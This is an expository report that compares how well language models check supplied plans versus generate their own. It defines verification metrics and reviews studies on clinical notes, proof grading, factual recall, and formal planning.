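# Evaluating a supplied plan versus generating one: how language models compare

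## The two tasks and how the difference between them is measured

People ask language models such as ChatGPT and Claude about plans in two ways. They either supply a plan and ask whether it is sound, or describe a goal and the circumstances and ask what to do. Doctors can ask about treatment decisions in either way, and scientists can do the same with designs for experiments. Many people expect models to be better at evaluating a plan than at generating one, much as a diner can tell that a soup is too salty without being able to cook one. That may be true only for some plans. It is hard to test because researchers use the same words for quite different measurements.

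Suppose a doctor is treating a 70-year-old man with pneumonia, reduced kidney function and a recorded allergy to penicillin. She has drafted a plan of amoxicillin for seven days, rest, and a visit in two weeks. She can paste the draft into a model and ask if it is safe, which makes the draft a *supplied plan*. Or she can give the model only the facts and ask how to treat him. The model's answer is then an *originated plan*, written from a goal and background facts without a draft.

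Her draft contains an *error of commission*, something wrong that is written in the plan, because amoxicillin is a penicillin. It also contains an *error of omission*, because it doesn't say what the patient should do if he gets worse before the visit. Checking a plan and writing one are different tasks, and skill at either does not guarantee skill at the other. A model that checks the draft has to notice both errors, while a model that starts from the facts has to choose a drug, adjust the dose for the patient's kidney function, set the duration and remember to include the instruction about getting worse.

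### What "evaluate" can mean

The doctor's question calls for *verification*, which means deciding whether a given answer, step or plan is correct or sound. In its simplest form, the reply is yes or no. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) tested this form on pairs of clinical notes that differ by a single sentence. In one pair, the correct note names the bacterium Haemophilus influenzae and the faulty one names Streptococcus pneumoniae. The model reads one note at a time and reports whether it contains an error. Random guessing would get half the notes right, but both notes of a pair only a quarter of the time. Thirteen of the 15 models did worse than that on pairs. None had more than 70 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the largest current systems, but it shows how low a model can score when the test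 includes the correct version of every faulty note.

Choosing between two plans is a different task because the model can compare them. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) pairs experiments from published machine-learning papers with copies that contain a *planted flaw*, an error inserted deliberately so that the researchers know the right verdict. The typical edit changes 2% of a text of about a thousand words. Each model is asked twice to pick the sounder design, once with the original listed first and once with it listed second. Random guessing would be right on 50% of single presentations and would get both orders right 25% of the time. A model that always picked the first option would also score 50% on single presentations, but it would never get both orders right.

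Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in about 66% of single presentations, but it was correct in both orders in only 43% of cases. The strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, were correct in both orders in 78–79% of cases, on a set from which the researchers had removed the items that a panel of models already solved. In one exchange, a model treated excluding failed runs from a success rate as a red flag in one order and as an ideal remedy in the other.

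The doctor can use a score of 7 out of 10 only after someone decides what score is good enough, even though a scale seems to give more detail than a yes or no. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared three formats by having models label answers correct or incorrect, score them from 1 to 10, and judge them in knockout tournaments. The formats often singled out different answers.

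A *critique* is a written account of what is wrong with a plan, and it can disagree with the verdict that accompanies it. In the clinical-notes study, models cited a sentence as evidence when they called a note faulty. In most cases where a model called both notes faulty, it had correctly cited the sentence with the error in the faulty note, even though it was wrong about the clean one. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), some judges appeared to recognise an error without treating it as a reason to flag the case. Those judges would get credit if a study graded their critiques, but not if it graded their verdicts.

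Forecasting whether a plan will succeed differs from the other evaluation tasks more than it seems to, because a sound treatment can fail in a particular patient and a badly designed experiment can still reach a true result. A forecaster needs to know how often similar plans succeed, which someone looking for flaws can ignore. A claim that a model "evaluates plans well" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these tasks the model did.

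### Two meanings of "without prompting"

Generating something "without prompting" can mean writing a plan from a goal when no draft is supplied, or volunteering an objection or an alternative that nobody requested. People often confuse the two. Suppose the doctor pastes in her draft and asks the model to turn it into a letter for the patient. She has supplied a plan but has not asked for an evaluation. Whether the model mentions the allergy depends on its initiative, and a model may have the relevant knowledge and still not mention it.

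Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, measured how often models point out errors in a problem with and without being asked to check for them. They planted contradictions and faulty steps in mathematics problems. In one, 10% of a library's 50 books are in German, and a sentence later 20% are. They gave each flawed problem to fifteen models twice, once as an ordinary question and once with an instruction to check the premises for errors. OpenAI's o4-mini pointed out the flaw in 4.0% of cases without the instruction and 74.2% with it. GPT-4.1 went from 28.2% to 73.2%. The highest rate without the instruction was DeepSeek-V3's, at only 40.5%.

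These models are from early 2025, and newer ones may well point out flaws more often, but the weakness remains. *RPCBench* (2026) tested 11 more recent models on requests for recommendations with flawed premises, and they detected the flaw about half the time on average (0.515). Models that detected a flaw could usually locate it and respond sensibly, so most of the loss came from failing to detect it. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the higher figure does not prove that models have improved.

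To compare how well a model evaluates and generates plans, a researcher has to ask it explicitly to judge a plan in the first task and show it no draft in the second. Raising objections without being asked is a separate ability, and counting it in either score makes both harder to interpret.

### Is checking easier than producing?

The psychological argument for checking is that recognition is easier than recall. Most people can pick a name from a list more easily than they can bring it to mind. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, apply this idea to language models, arguing that "Is Paris the capital of France?" should be easier to answer than "What is the capital of France?" They add that a verdict only requires choosing between two words, while an answer is a sequence drawn from the whole vocabulary, and each further word is another chance to go wrong. Part of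 the apparent advantage comes from chance, because a model that knows nothing is still right half the time when there are only two possible replies.

The mathematical argument comes from the theory of computation. Solving a sudoku may take an hour, but checking the finished grid takes a minute. Problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly form a class called NP. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some of these problems are far harder to solve than to check, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP. Davidson and colleagues distinguish this computational asymmetry from the factual one and add an aesthetic kind, in which a reader can recognise great prose without being able to write it. Plans seem to involve all three kinds. The right dose is a fact, the rule that two drugs must not clash is a constraint that a checker can test, and the judgement that a research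 question is worth a year's work is closer to taste.

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei, July 2025) argues for the asymmetry but also gives cases where it disappears or reverses. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anybody can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it benefits a population would take years. Wei also notes that preparation can make checking easier, as an answer key does for a mathematics test. A clinical guideline probably does something similar for the parts of a treatment plan that it covers.

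The usual objection to the mathematical argument that checking is easier than finding is that it assumes its conclusion. Sudoku and passwords come to mind as examples because they are in NP, which already means that their solutions are easy to check. The argument therefore shows only that checking is easier than finding when checking is easy. Outside NP, checking can be harder than finding. For example, anyone can write a computer program that stops, but no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will stop.

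Defenders can reasonably reply that a customer who wants a program that stops doesn't have to work out whether an obscure one does. She can send it back and ask for one that obviously stops. And if a reviewer points out a particular bug, confirming it is usually quick. But confirming that a plan has a flaw is very different from establishing that it has none. The doctor can confirm in seconds that amoxicillin is a penicillin, but no comparable check establishes that her plan lacks nothing, and fixing one flaw after another doesn't establish it either.

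*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a 2024 essay, uses everyday examples to dispute a view it attributes to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, that checking solutions is generally easy. According to the essay, most household goods probably have defects that buyers never notice because they don't know what to look for. Unlike with a sudoku, nobody can write down a test that identifies the refrigerator that best serves one's long-term values. In another example, 100 workers each build one part of a product that works only if every part does. When the product fails, a worker may still be unable to tell whether their own part was good.

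One reader objected that a buyer with limited time only needs a purchase that improves life, not the best possible refrigerator, and that civilisation depends on trusting other people's work. Another argued that picking a refrigerator isn't a "problem" in the theorist's sense, so its absence from NP proves little. A third comment, the most relevant to supplied plans, was that people who produce something can stay within what they understand, while people who check others' work have to deal with whatever they are given. A model that writes its own pneumonia plan can use a standard regimen, but a model that checks the doctor's plan may have to decide whether an unusual one is wrong or merely unfamiliar.

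The optimists seem to be right about single, identifiable mistakes, but the sceptics seem to be right about the soundness of a whole plan, which requires that nothing is missing and depends partly on evidence that doesn't exist yet. If so, models should be better at catching a wrong dose than a missing step, and *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* reports a pattern of this kind.

Both camps are also arguing about problems in general, whereas a particular trained model may fail at an easy check. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) reports that every model tested solved at least 94.7% of the mathematics problems, but the best of them correctly graded only 83.4% of solutions that reached the right answer by flawed reasoning. The general argument is therefore a source of hypotheses that only measurement can settle.

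### Three quantities with one name

Papers report a *generation-verification gap*, the difference between how well a model verifies answers and how well it produces them, but they use the term for at least three different quantities. This report calls them the accuracy difference, the filtering gain and the selection shortfall.

The accuracy difference is the literal reading, verification accuracy minus generation accuracy. Davidson and colleagues use it for facts. They ask a model to produce an answer, and separately ask it to accept the right answer and reject a wrong one. Their definition includes a term for how often users propose wrong answers, written α. Verification accuracy is then

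(1 − α) × (share of right answers accepted) + α × (share of wrong answers rejected).

They subtract the larger of α and 1 − α from this score, since a model could score that much by always giving the more common verdict. If one user in ten proposes a wrong answer, a model has to score above 90% to do better than calling every answer correct.

Song and colleagues had something else in mind when they made the generation-verification gap the central measure of their study of self-improvement. A model writes many answers to a question and then judges them, an arrangement called *self-verification*. The researchers discard the answers that the model rejects, or give them less weight, and compare the quality of what is left with the quality of the original batch. That improvement is the filtering gain:

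filtering gain = (share of correct answers among those kept) − (share of correct answers among all those written).

The gain can be zero or negative, and it usually was for the smallest models that Song and colleagues tried. They also define a relative version that divides the gain by the room left for improvement, because a model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point.

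In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same quantity, which they call "verifier gain". Across 37 models and nine benchmarks, they had models judge their own answers and those of other models. Models gained least from checking their own work and most from checking answers by models of a different family. A filtering gain measured through self-verification may therefore be a poor guide to how a model will treat a doctor's draft, because the doctor's mistakes need not resemble the model's.

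The selection shortfall comes from Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*. A model writes K answers to each question, and a verifier picks one. Pass@K is the share of questions for which at least one of the K answers is correct. The success rate is the share for which the verifier's pick is correct. Then

selection shortfall = Pass@K − success rate.

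A large shortfall means that the verifier fails to find good answers that are among the candidates, whereas a large accuracy difference is, at least on its face, a good sign for verification. Two papers can therefore both report "a large generation-verification gap" and mean opposite things. The title of the weak-verifiers paper refers to *shrinking* the gap, which makes sense only if the gap is the shortfall.

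### A worked example

Suppose a model writes 100 treatment plans, and 30 of them are sound. The same model then judges the plans, accepting 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. It accepts 27 sound plans and rejects 3, and it accepts 14 unsound plans and rejects 56, so 83 of its 100 verdicts (27 + 56) are right.

Comparing the model's 83% accuracy as a judge with its 30% success rate as a planner overstates how much better it is at judging. A judge that rejected every plan without reading it would be right 70 times out of 100, and the model does only 13 points better than that. Of the 41 plans it accepts, 27 (66%) are sound, so a person who acted on an accepted plan would be acting on a bad one about a third of the time. That is still much better than acting on an unfiltered plan, since only 30% of those are sound. The filtering gain is therefore 36 percentage points.

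The selection shortfall calculation assumes that the model writes five plans for each patient and the judge picks any plan it accepts, or any of the five if it accepts none. If the plans succeed or fail independently, at least one is sound for 83% of patients. The table compares this judge with a perfect one and two useless ones. All entries except verdict accuracy are in percentage points.

| Judge | Verdict accuracy | Accuracy difference | Filtering gain | Selection shortfall |
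|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 50% | 20 | 0 | 53 |
| Rejects every plan | 70% | 40 | undefined (nothing kept) | 53 |
| The judge in the example | 83% | 53 | 36 | 22 |
| Perfect judge | 100% | 70 | 70 | 0 |

Flipping a coin requires no medical knowledge, yet the coin's row shows an accuracy difference of 20 points in favour of verification. As the judges improve, the shortfall falls to zero and the filtering gain rises. The independence assumption is generous, since a model that misinterprets a patient's case will tend to do so in all five attempts. These repeated errors would lower the 83%, and the shortfall with it, even if the judge were no better.

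If the same judge now reviews 100 drafts by experienced doctors, 80 of which are sound, it accepts 72 of the sound drafts and 4 of the 20 unsound ones, so 95% of the accepted drafts are sound. The judge is no better than before; only the *base rate*, the share of drafts that are sound, has changed. The problem now lies in its rejections. Of the 24 drafts it rejects, 8 are sound, so a third of its rejections are *false alarms*, meaning sound plans that the evaluator marks as flawed. A doctor who sees that one objection in three is groundless may soon stop reading them and miss the one about the penicillin.

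Real judges can be much more lenient than this imaginary one. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models judge feedback on faulty Python programs by high-school students. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked good because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be right about 91% of the time on this feedback, slightly less often than one that approved everything. In the example where 30% of plans are sound, only 35% of the plans this judge accepted would be sound, barely more than without filtering.

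### What a fair comparison needs

One solution is to report the judge's accuracy on sound and unsound plans separately, or to average the two rates. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for the average. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of positives and the share of negatives that a judge labels correctly, and Youden's J is the sum of those shares minus one. The judge in the example has a balanced accuracy of 85% and a J of 0.70 on both sets of plans, although its plain accuracy is 83% on one and 88% on the other. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50% and a J of zero, whatever the mix of plans.

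The popular F1 score has no such fixed reference point, because it ignores true negatives. Zhang and Beheshti point out that on an evenly split set of notes, a model that always answers "error" earns an F1 of two-thirds, though it never judges both notes in a pair correctly. Balanced accuracy is good for comparing judges, but the doctor can't use it alone to decide how far to trust the verdict in front of her. She also needs the base rate of errors, which hardly anyone knows for users' drafts.

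A judge's two rates also depend on the prompt, so a score for "the model as evaluator" is partly a score for one particular prompt. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), researchers showed a model a few worked examples before asking it to judge answers to questions about videos. When most of the examples ended in acceptance, the model accepted about 82% of answers, some 27 points more on one dataset and 16 points more on another than with examples without that imbalance. Examples that mostly ended in rejection had almost no effect.

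The generation score has the same weakness, though it is less visible, because another model often grades the generated plans. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that an imperfect judge inflates the score when true quality is low and deflates it when true quality is high. The judge in the example would rate 41% of the model's plans as sound when 30% are, and 76% of the doctors' drafts as sound when 80% are. A researcher who knows the judge's error rates can correct for this. Otherwise, a poor verifier's errors distort the generation score that verification is supposed to be compared with.

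Last, the plans that models check must be comparable in difficulty to the plans they write. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Variation in Verification*, across 12 benchmarks, that stronger models make errors that are harder for a verifier to detect, and that verifiers recognise correct answers more readily when the problem is easy. So a study that tests checking on crude planted flaws and writing on difficult real patients will show that models check better than they write, and the choice of material may account for the whole difference.

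Raw scores on the two tasks can be compared only if both tasks use the same items and the chance levels and base rates are known. For the doctor's patient, a fair test would ask the model, in separate conversations, to judge a sound draft, judge the draft with amoxicillin, and write a plan from the facts alone. The same physicians would mark all the plans without knowing who wrote them. The researchers would repeat the test with enough patients to report both how often the model catches flawed drafts and how often it wrongly flags sound ones.

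## Problems whose answers can be checked: mathematics, facts and formal planning

The cleanest comparisons between checking and producing come from problems with known answers. Anyone with the right reference can mark a sum, a basketball score or a delivery route, but there is no answer key for treating the doctor's patient. On problems with known answers, models usually check better than they produce, though the difference is smaller than the headline figures suggest, and there are exceptions that matter for plans.

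### Checking a proof step by step

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can tell the correct steps of a proof from the incorrect ones. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions to 80 recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts, most of them with advanced training in mathematics, then spent over 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps in 200 of those solutions. They also counted a step as wrong if it rested on an earlier mistake. By that standard, 58% of the steps were correct. The share of fully correct solutions was much lower, because a single wrong step makes a proof incorrect. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were fully correct.

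Each model then judged every step of its own solutions. For each problem, the researchers compared the share of steps the model got right with the share of its verdicts that matched the experts' marks. On all but a few problems, the verdicts were right more often than the steps. Pandit and colleagues conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving, and that a verifier may not need to be as strong as the model it checks.

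However, that comparison sets a low standard. Suppose a model gets six of the ten steps in a solution right and then approves all ten. Six of its verdicts are right, which equals its score as a solver. Approving everything always produces this tie, so a model scores higher as a checker than as a solver whenever it rejects more wrong steps than right ones. That takes real skill, but far less than certifying a proof does.

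The 29 models in the full test varied widely in this skill. GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on single steps, while GPT-4.1 scored 56% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 54%, barely better than guessing. Nearly all the weak models failed by approving almost every step. One open model, Seed-OSS-36B, approved a step that made a general claim but proved it for only a single value.

Accuracy also depended on how the question was asked. Gemini 2.5 Pro's balanced accuracy was 52.5% when the researchers asked for the first wrong step in a solution, and 66.1% when they had it label every step and worked out the first error from the labels. Extra reasoning before the verdict also helped the models they tried it on, but taking a majority vote over many quick verdicts did not.

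Giving a proof a mark is harder than labelling its steps. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US Olympiad, choosing each error so that the solution would lose a set number of its seven marks. This gave them 48 flawed or sound solutions with known grades. They measured agreement using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

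Two human experts reached 0.76, but no model reached 0.70, even when given the official solution and marking scheme. Without them, the best model score was 0.53, because a model had to work out the mathematics before it could judge an attempt. Overly generous marking was again common. Even with the official solution, Gemini 3 Pro's marks were too high by about 1.4 on average, and Kimi K2.5's by more than 2.

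One remedy was to have the model write an argument for every possible mark from 0 to 7 and then judge the arguments, which raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts from 0.45 to 0.63. But this method needs an official solution to compare against, which somebody with a new research plan doesn't have. The evidence also comes from only six problems, and newer models may well grade better.

### Picking one answer out of eight

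Choosing the correct answer is a different task from finding wrong steps. Jain, in *The Self-Verification Cliff* (2026), tested this choice on 86 problems from the AIME, an American school competition in which every answer is a whole number. GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight solutions to each problem and used its own judgement to pick one. At least one of the eight was correct on 47 problems (54.7%), but the model picked a correct one on only 36 (41.9%).

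This result is compatible with *Hard2Verify*, though the two seem to conflict, because the studies use different baselines. *Hard2Verify* in effect compares the checker with one that approves everything. Jain compares it with a perfect checker that always finds the correct answer when there is one, so the 12.8 points are a selection shortfall. A mediocre checker does better than the first baseline but worse than the second.

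Jain reports that GPT-5.4-mini recovered 36% of its "headroom" on AIME. If headroom means the gap between the success rate of a single attempt and 54.7%, then a single attempt was right on about 30 of the 86 problems. On that reading, choosing among eight attempts gained about six problems and missed about eleven more that it could have gained.

A judge can assess most answers correctly and still pick a wrong one more often than not. Suppose that one of eight answers is right, and that the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. About 81% of its verdicts are correct, but on average it accepts 1.4 of the seven wrong answers. If it picks at random from the answers it accepts, it picks the right one about 47% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random pick from all eight.

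This problem arises when a scientist asks a model for eight experiments and then asks it to choose the best one, but not when a doctor wants a verdict on one draft.

Jain makes two further claims that need more evidence. The first is that the shortfall grows with ability. The better of the two models tested had the larger shortfall, but two models are too few to show a trend. The second is that an outside verifier helps only if it is at least as capable as the model that wrote the answers. A stronger verifier from another family produced a gain of 3.5 percentage points and a weaker one a loss of 2.3, but on 86 problems those are differences of only three problems and two.

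### Facts that a model recognises but cannot recall

A model can work through a proof using what the proof contains, but it has to have learned a fact such as a drug's maximum dose. To track how models learn facts, Davidson and colleagues invented some that no model could have seen in earlier training, such as the cure for "Blue Striped Axzazari disease", and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. As training went on, they asked each model to state the fact, to confirm it, and to reject a false version.

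The models learned to verify a fact before they could state it. For a while, a model could recognise the name of a cure, for example, but not produce it. This difference usually disappeared with more training. It returned when the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, because the ability to state the earlier facts fell sharply while the ability to recognise them declined slowly.

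Models show the same pattern with real facts, depending on how much people have written about them. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models about closing prices on the American stock market, which the web covers densely, basketball scores, which it covers less, and winning lottery numbers, which hardly anyone discusses. When a fact had very little coverage, the models could neither state nor verify it. With more coverage, they could verify it but often not state it, and with plenty they could do both. The models reached that last stage sooner for recent events than for old ones, and never fully reached it for lottery numbers.

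For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the correct score half the time. When given a score to check, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Correcting for lucky guesses with Youden's J gives 0.68 for checking, still higher than the 0.50 for stating the score. If medicine works the same way, checking should help most with moderately well-known facts, such as an uncommon drug interaction, and add little for the standard dose of a common antibiotic.

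The advantage reverses when facts change, and models become better at stating a fact than at verifying it. Davidson and colleagues rewrote the training sentences so that an invented fact had a new answer. The models gave the new answer when asked to state the fact, but accepted both the new and old answers when asked to verify it, which the researchers call a "multi-verse" state. This is probably because the new sentences didn't include the information that the old answer had become false, which news and textbooks often omit too.

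They used the weekly American song charts and found a milder version in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position in a neighbouring week than another top-ten song.

This could be the most important of the factual results for treatment plans, although the study did not test medical guidelines. A model that would recommend the current regimen if asked might still approve a draft containing an outdated one. In that case, the doctor would learn more by asking for the current recommendation than by asking whether her draft is acceptable.

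Higher reasoning effort did not solve the problem either. Overall accuracy at stating and verifying facts stayed about the same, and OpenAI's models became more likely to accept both true and false statements. The smallest of them, GPT-5.4 Nano, sensibly declined to answer most questions about poorly covered facts, but was not as cautious when asked to verify them.

### Whose answer the model is checking

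Lu and colleagues offer two explanations for why models gain so little from checking their own answers. The first is that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose answers resembled their own. They measured resemblance by converting each model's solutions into numerical vectors that represent their meaning and calculating how close different models' vectors were. Better solvers were more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or their own model family, and slightly less likely to approve wrong answers from models in other families.

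The other explanation is that some models already check their work while solving the problem, so the errors that remain are ones they have already missed once. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The models that checked as they went were also the ones that gained almost nothing from a separate check afterwards.

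A model checking a doctor's draft has the advantage that someone else wrote it, but a good doctor's errors are harder to spot. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Their examples suggest that weak models' errors are easier to catch because weak models contradict themselves, which a reader can notice without knowing the answer. A strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason from that mistake without further error.

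*Hard2Verify* shows something similar among more capable models. All three verifiers found errors most easily in the proofs of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest model at writing proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both had the most trouble finding errors in Gemini's proofs, so some apparent self-preference may simply reflect errors that are harder to find.

On hard problems, verifiers make more of the opposite mistake, the false alarm, in which they reject a correct solution. Examples from Zhou and colleagues suggest that a verifier often solves the problem itself and compares the results, so when its own solution is wrong, it marks the correct one as faulty. A model could reject a doctor's unusual but sound plan for a difficult patient in the same way.

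Better solvers are generally better verifiers, but the relationship is uneven. In Zhou and colleagues' data, verification improved steadily with solving ability on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%, and GPT-4o offered little advantage over a model with 7 billion parameters. These were models of 2024 and early 2025, so the problems that count as hard have certainly changed, but it is harder to say whether the plateau has too.

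Lu and colleagues found that filtering answers through a verifier helped more with sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than with questions of general or scientific knowledge. They explain that verifying a fact takes much the same knowledge as supplying it. With the invented diseases, however, models could recognise a cure before they could name it. The results probably conflict because Lu and colleagues used multiple-choice knowledge questions, so the solver was picking from a list and the verifier had no failure of recall to correct. Writing a treatment plan from scratch does require recall, so the result for invented facts may be the better guide for such plans.

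### Plans that a program can check

Formal planning is the closest of these subjects to the plans people make. A formal planning problem has a starting situation, a goal and a set of permitted actions, each with requirements and effects. Suppose a truck and a package are in Paris, and the package has to reach London. Loading the package requires it to be in the same city as the truck. Driving takes the truck to a connected city. Unloading requires the package to be in the truck, and leaves it in the city where the truck is.

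The plan "load, drive to London, unload" works. A program can confirm this by checking that each action's requirements are met, updating the situation after each action, and comparing the final situation with the goal. The plan "drive to London, load, unload" contains an error of commission, and the program stops at "load" because the package is still in Paris. The plan "load, drive to London" contains an error of omission. Every action in it is allowed, but the program rejects the plan because the package is still in the truck at the end.

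In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) tested whether GPT-4, a 2023 model, could improve its answers to such problems by criticising them. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers into an expression that equals 24. In graph colouring, it must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. Blocksworld is a planning problem about stacking blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with the familiar names disguised.

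GPT-4 proposed an answer, judged it in a separate query, and tried again if it found fault, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, the researchers replaced the judge with a program that is always right. In another variant, they removed the feedback and let GPT-4 answer the same question up to 15 times, stopping when the program accepted an answer. The table gives the share of 100 problems solved in each setup. Its last column comes from a separate count of how often GPT-4 rejected correct answers.

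| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 judges itself | Program replies "right" or "wrong" | 15 fresh attempts, program accepts | Correct answers that GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% | 21% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% | 96% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% | 15% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% | 97% |

Self-criticism made GPT-4 worse on three of the four tasks, and the last column shows why. In graph colouring, it rejected 113 of 118 correct answers, so the loop kept replacing good colourings with worse ones. This problem was hard to see from its accuracy as a judge. In Mystery Blocksworld, 79.6% of its verdicts were right, but rejecting every plan would have scored 79.4%. In the Game of 24, it sometimes correctly calculated that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong.

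GPT-4's main fault on the two tasks where it did worst was thus raising false alarms, whereas the weak verifiers of Olympiad proofs approved nearly everything. Always trusting a model's objections more, or always trusting them less, would not correct both faults.

Telling GPT-4 where its first error was helped little more than telling it that the answer was wrong, except in Blocksworld, where naming the error raised the success rate from 60% to 87%. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from making many guesses and checking them reliably. They recommend using the model to suggest ideas and leaving a program to judge them.

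Recent models are no longer poor planners. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models 360 new planning problems of eight kinds. Their Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most 5 in a widely used older benchmark. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 problems, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the 234 solved by Scorpion Maidu, a specialised planning program that had won a track of the 2023 international planning competition. The program was limited to half an hour per problem and an ordinary amount of memory, and it used a tiny fraction of the energy that the models did.

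Familiar words account for only part of this success. When the researchers replaced every name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems, while GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152. In its written reasoning, Gemini often recognised four of the eight kinds of problem from their structure alone, so it may have drawn on similar problems seen in training. But it lost only seven problems in total on the four kinds it never recognised.

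The lead also varied by problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu 44 to 23 on a problem about making and serving sandwiches, but lost 16 to 31 on one about planetary rovers.

Corrêa and colleagues tested only the writing of plans and left the checking to a program, so their results don't show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro checks plans better than it writes them. Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, note that few researchers have studied plan checking. They cite a 2023 study that found models better at verifying plans than at generating them on one planning problem, but poor at both. Most of the evidence on checking formal plans is therefore older than the strong, recent evidence on writing them.

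### Which plans a network can learn to check

Sarrof and colleagues study mathematically whether a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, can learn to check long plans after training only on short ones. Their answer depends on what the actions in the plan do.

Take a bag of coloured balls. One action puts a red ball in, and another takes all the red balls out. Suppose first that the rules forbid pointless actions, so nobody may add red when red is already there or remove it when it isn't. A checker can then find out whether the bag contains red by counting:

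red in the bag = (1 if red was there at the start) + (number of additions) − (number of removals).

The result is always 1 or 0. Transformers are good at this kind of counting, and Sarrof and colleagues prove that they can learn to check such plans even when the plans are longer than those in training. They prove the same for problems in which actions can make facts true but never false.

Subtracting removals from additions can give the wrong answer if the rules allow actions that have no effect, such as adding red to a bag that already contains it. After "add red, add red, remove red", the formula gives 1, but the bag contains no red. The checker has to find the last action that changed whether the bag contained red, however far back it was. For some problems of this type, the theory predicts that a transformer trained on short plans will not generalize to long ones.

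Actions whose effects depend on the current situation can be harder still. In the game Lights Out, pressing a light switches it and its neighbours from on to off or from off to on. Whether a light ends up on depends on whether the number of presses affecting it was odd or even, and transformers are known to be bad at extending that calculation to longer sequences.

Experiments with small networks matched the predictions. The researchers trained the networks on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of 101 to 200. Accuracy stayed high where counting works, fell as plans got longer where pointless actions were allowed, and was no better than chance for Lights Out. They then rewrote Lights Out, without changing the game itself, so that each action named the assumed state of the lights it would change. With this version, the networks checked the longer plans perfectly.

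The theorem does not limit models like Gemini 3.1 Pro, because a reasoning model can write down the situation after every action and read it back, whereas the networks in the experiments had to give a verdict straight away. The rewritten game still suggests that an ordinary plan is easier to check when each step states when it applies. A checker reading "Continue the antibiotic if appropriate" has to reconstruct the patient's condition at that point, which is unnecessary if the plan says "On day three, if the fever has gone, continue the antibiotic."

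### Plans without a checker

A program can detect an omission in a plan for the truck problem because somebody wrote down the entire goal and every requirement of every action. The doctor's draft leaves out what the patient should do if he gets worse, and a program would detect this only if somebody had already listed that instruction as part of the goal. Nobody has a complete list of what a good treatment plan or a good experiment must contain, so a model asked to find what is missing has to supply the list itself.

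A sound plan also means something different in formal planning than in medicine or research. In formal planning, loading a package always puts it in the truck, so a valid plan always reaches its goal. An antibiotic sometimes fails, and an experiment is hardly worth running if its result is already certain. Corrêa and colleagues also accepted any plan that worked, however long, whereas a patient wants a good treatment, not just a permissible one. A high score in formal planning is good evidence that a model can keep track of many steps and constraints, but weak evidence that it can tell a promising study from a dull one.

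Some parts of real plans have this formal structure. A rule can link amoxicillin to a penicillin allergy, or a dose to a measure of kidney function. The results should carry over fairly directly to these parts. The lesson from Stechly and colleagues also applies, so a hospital that can write such a rule into its prescribing software has little reason to rely on a language model for that check.

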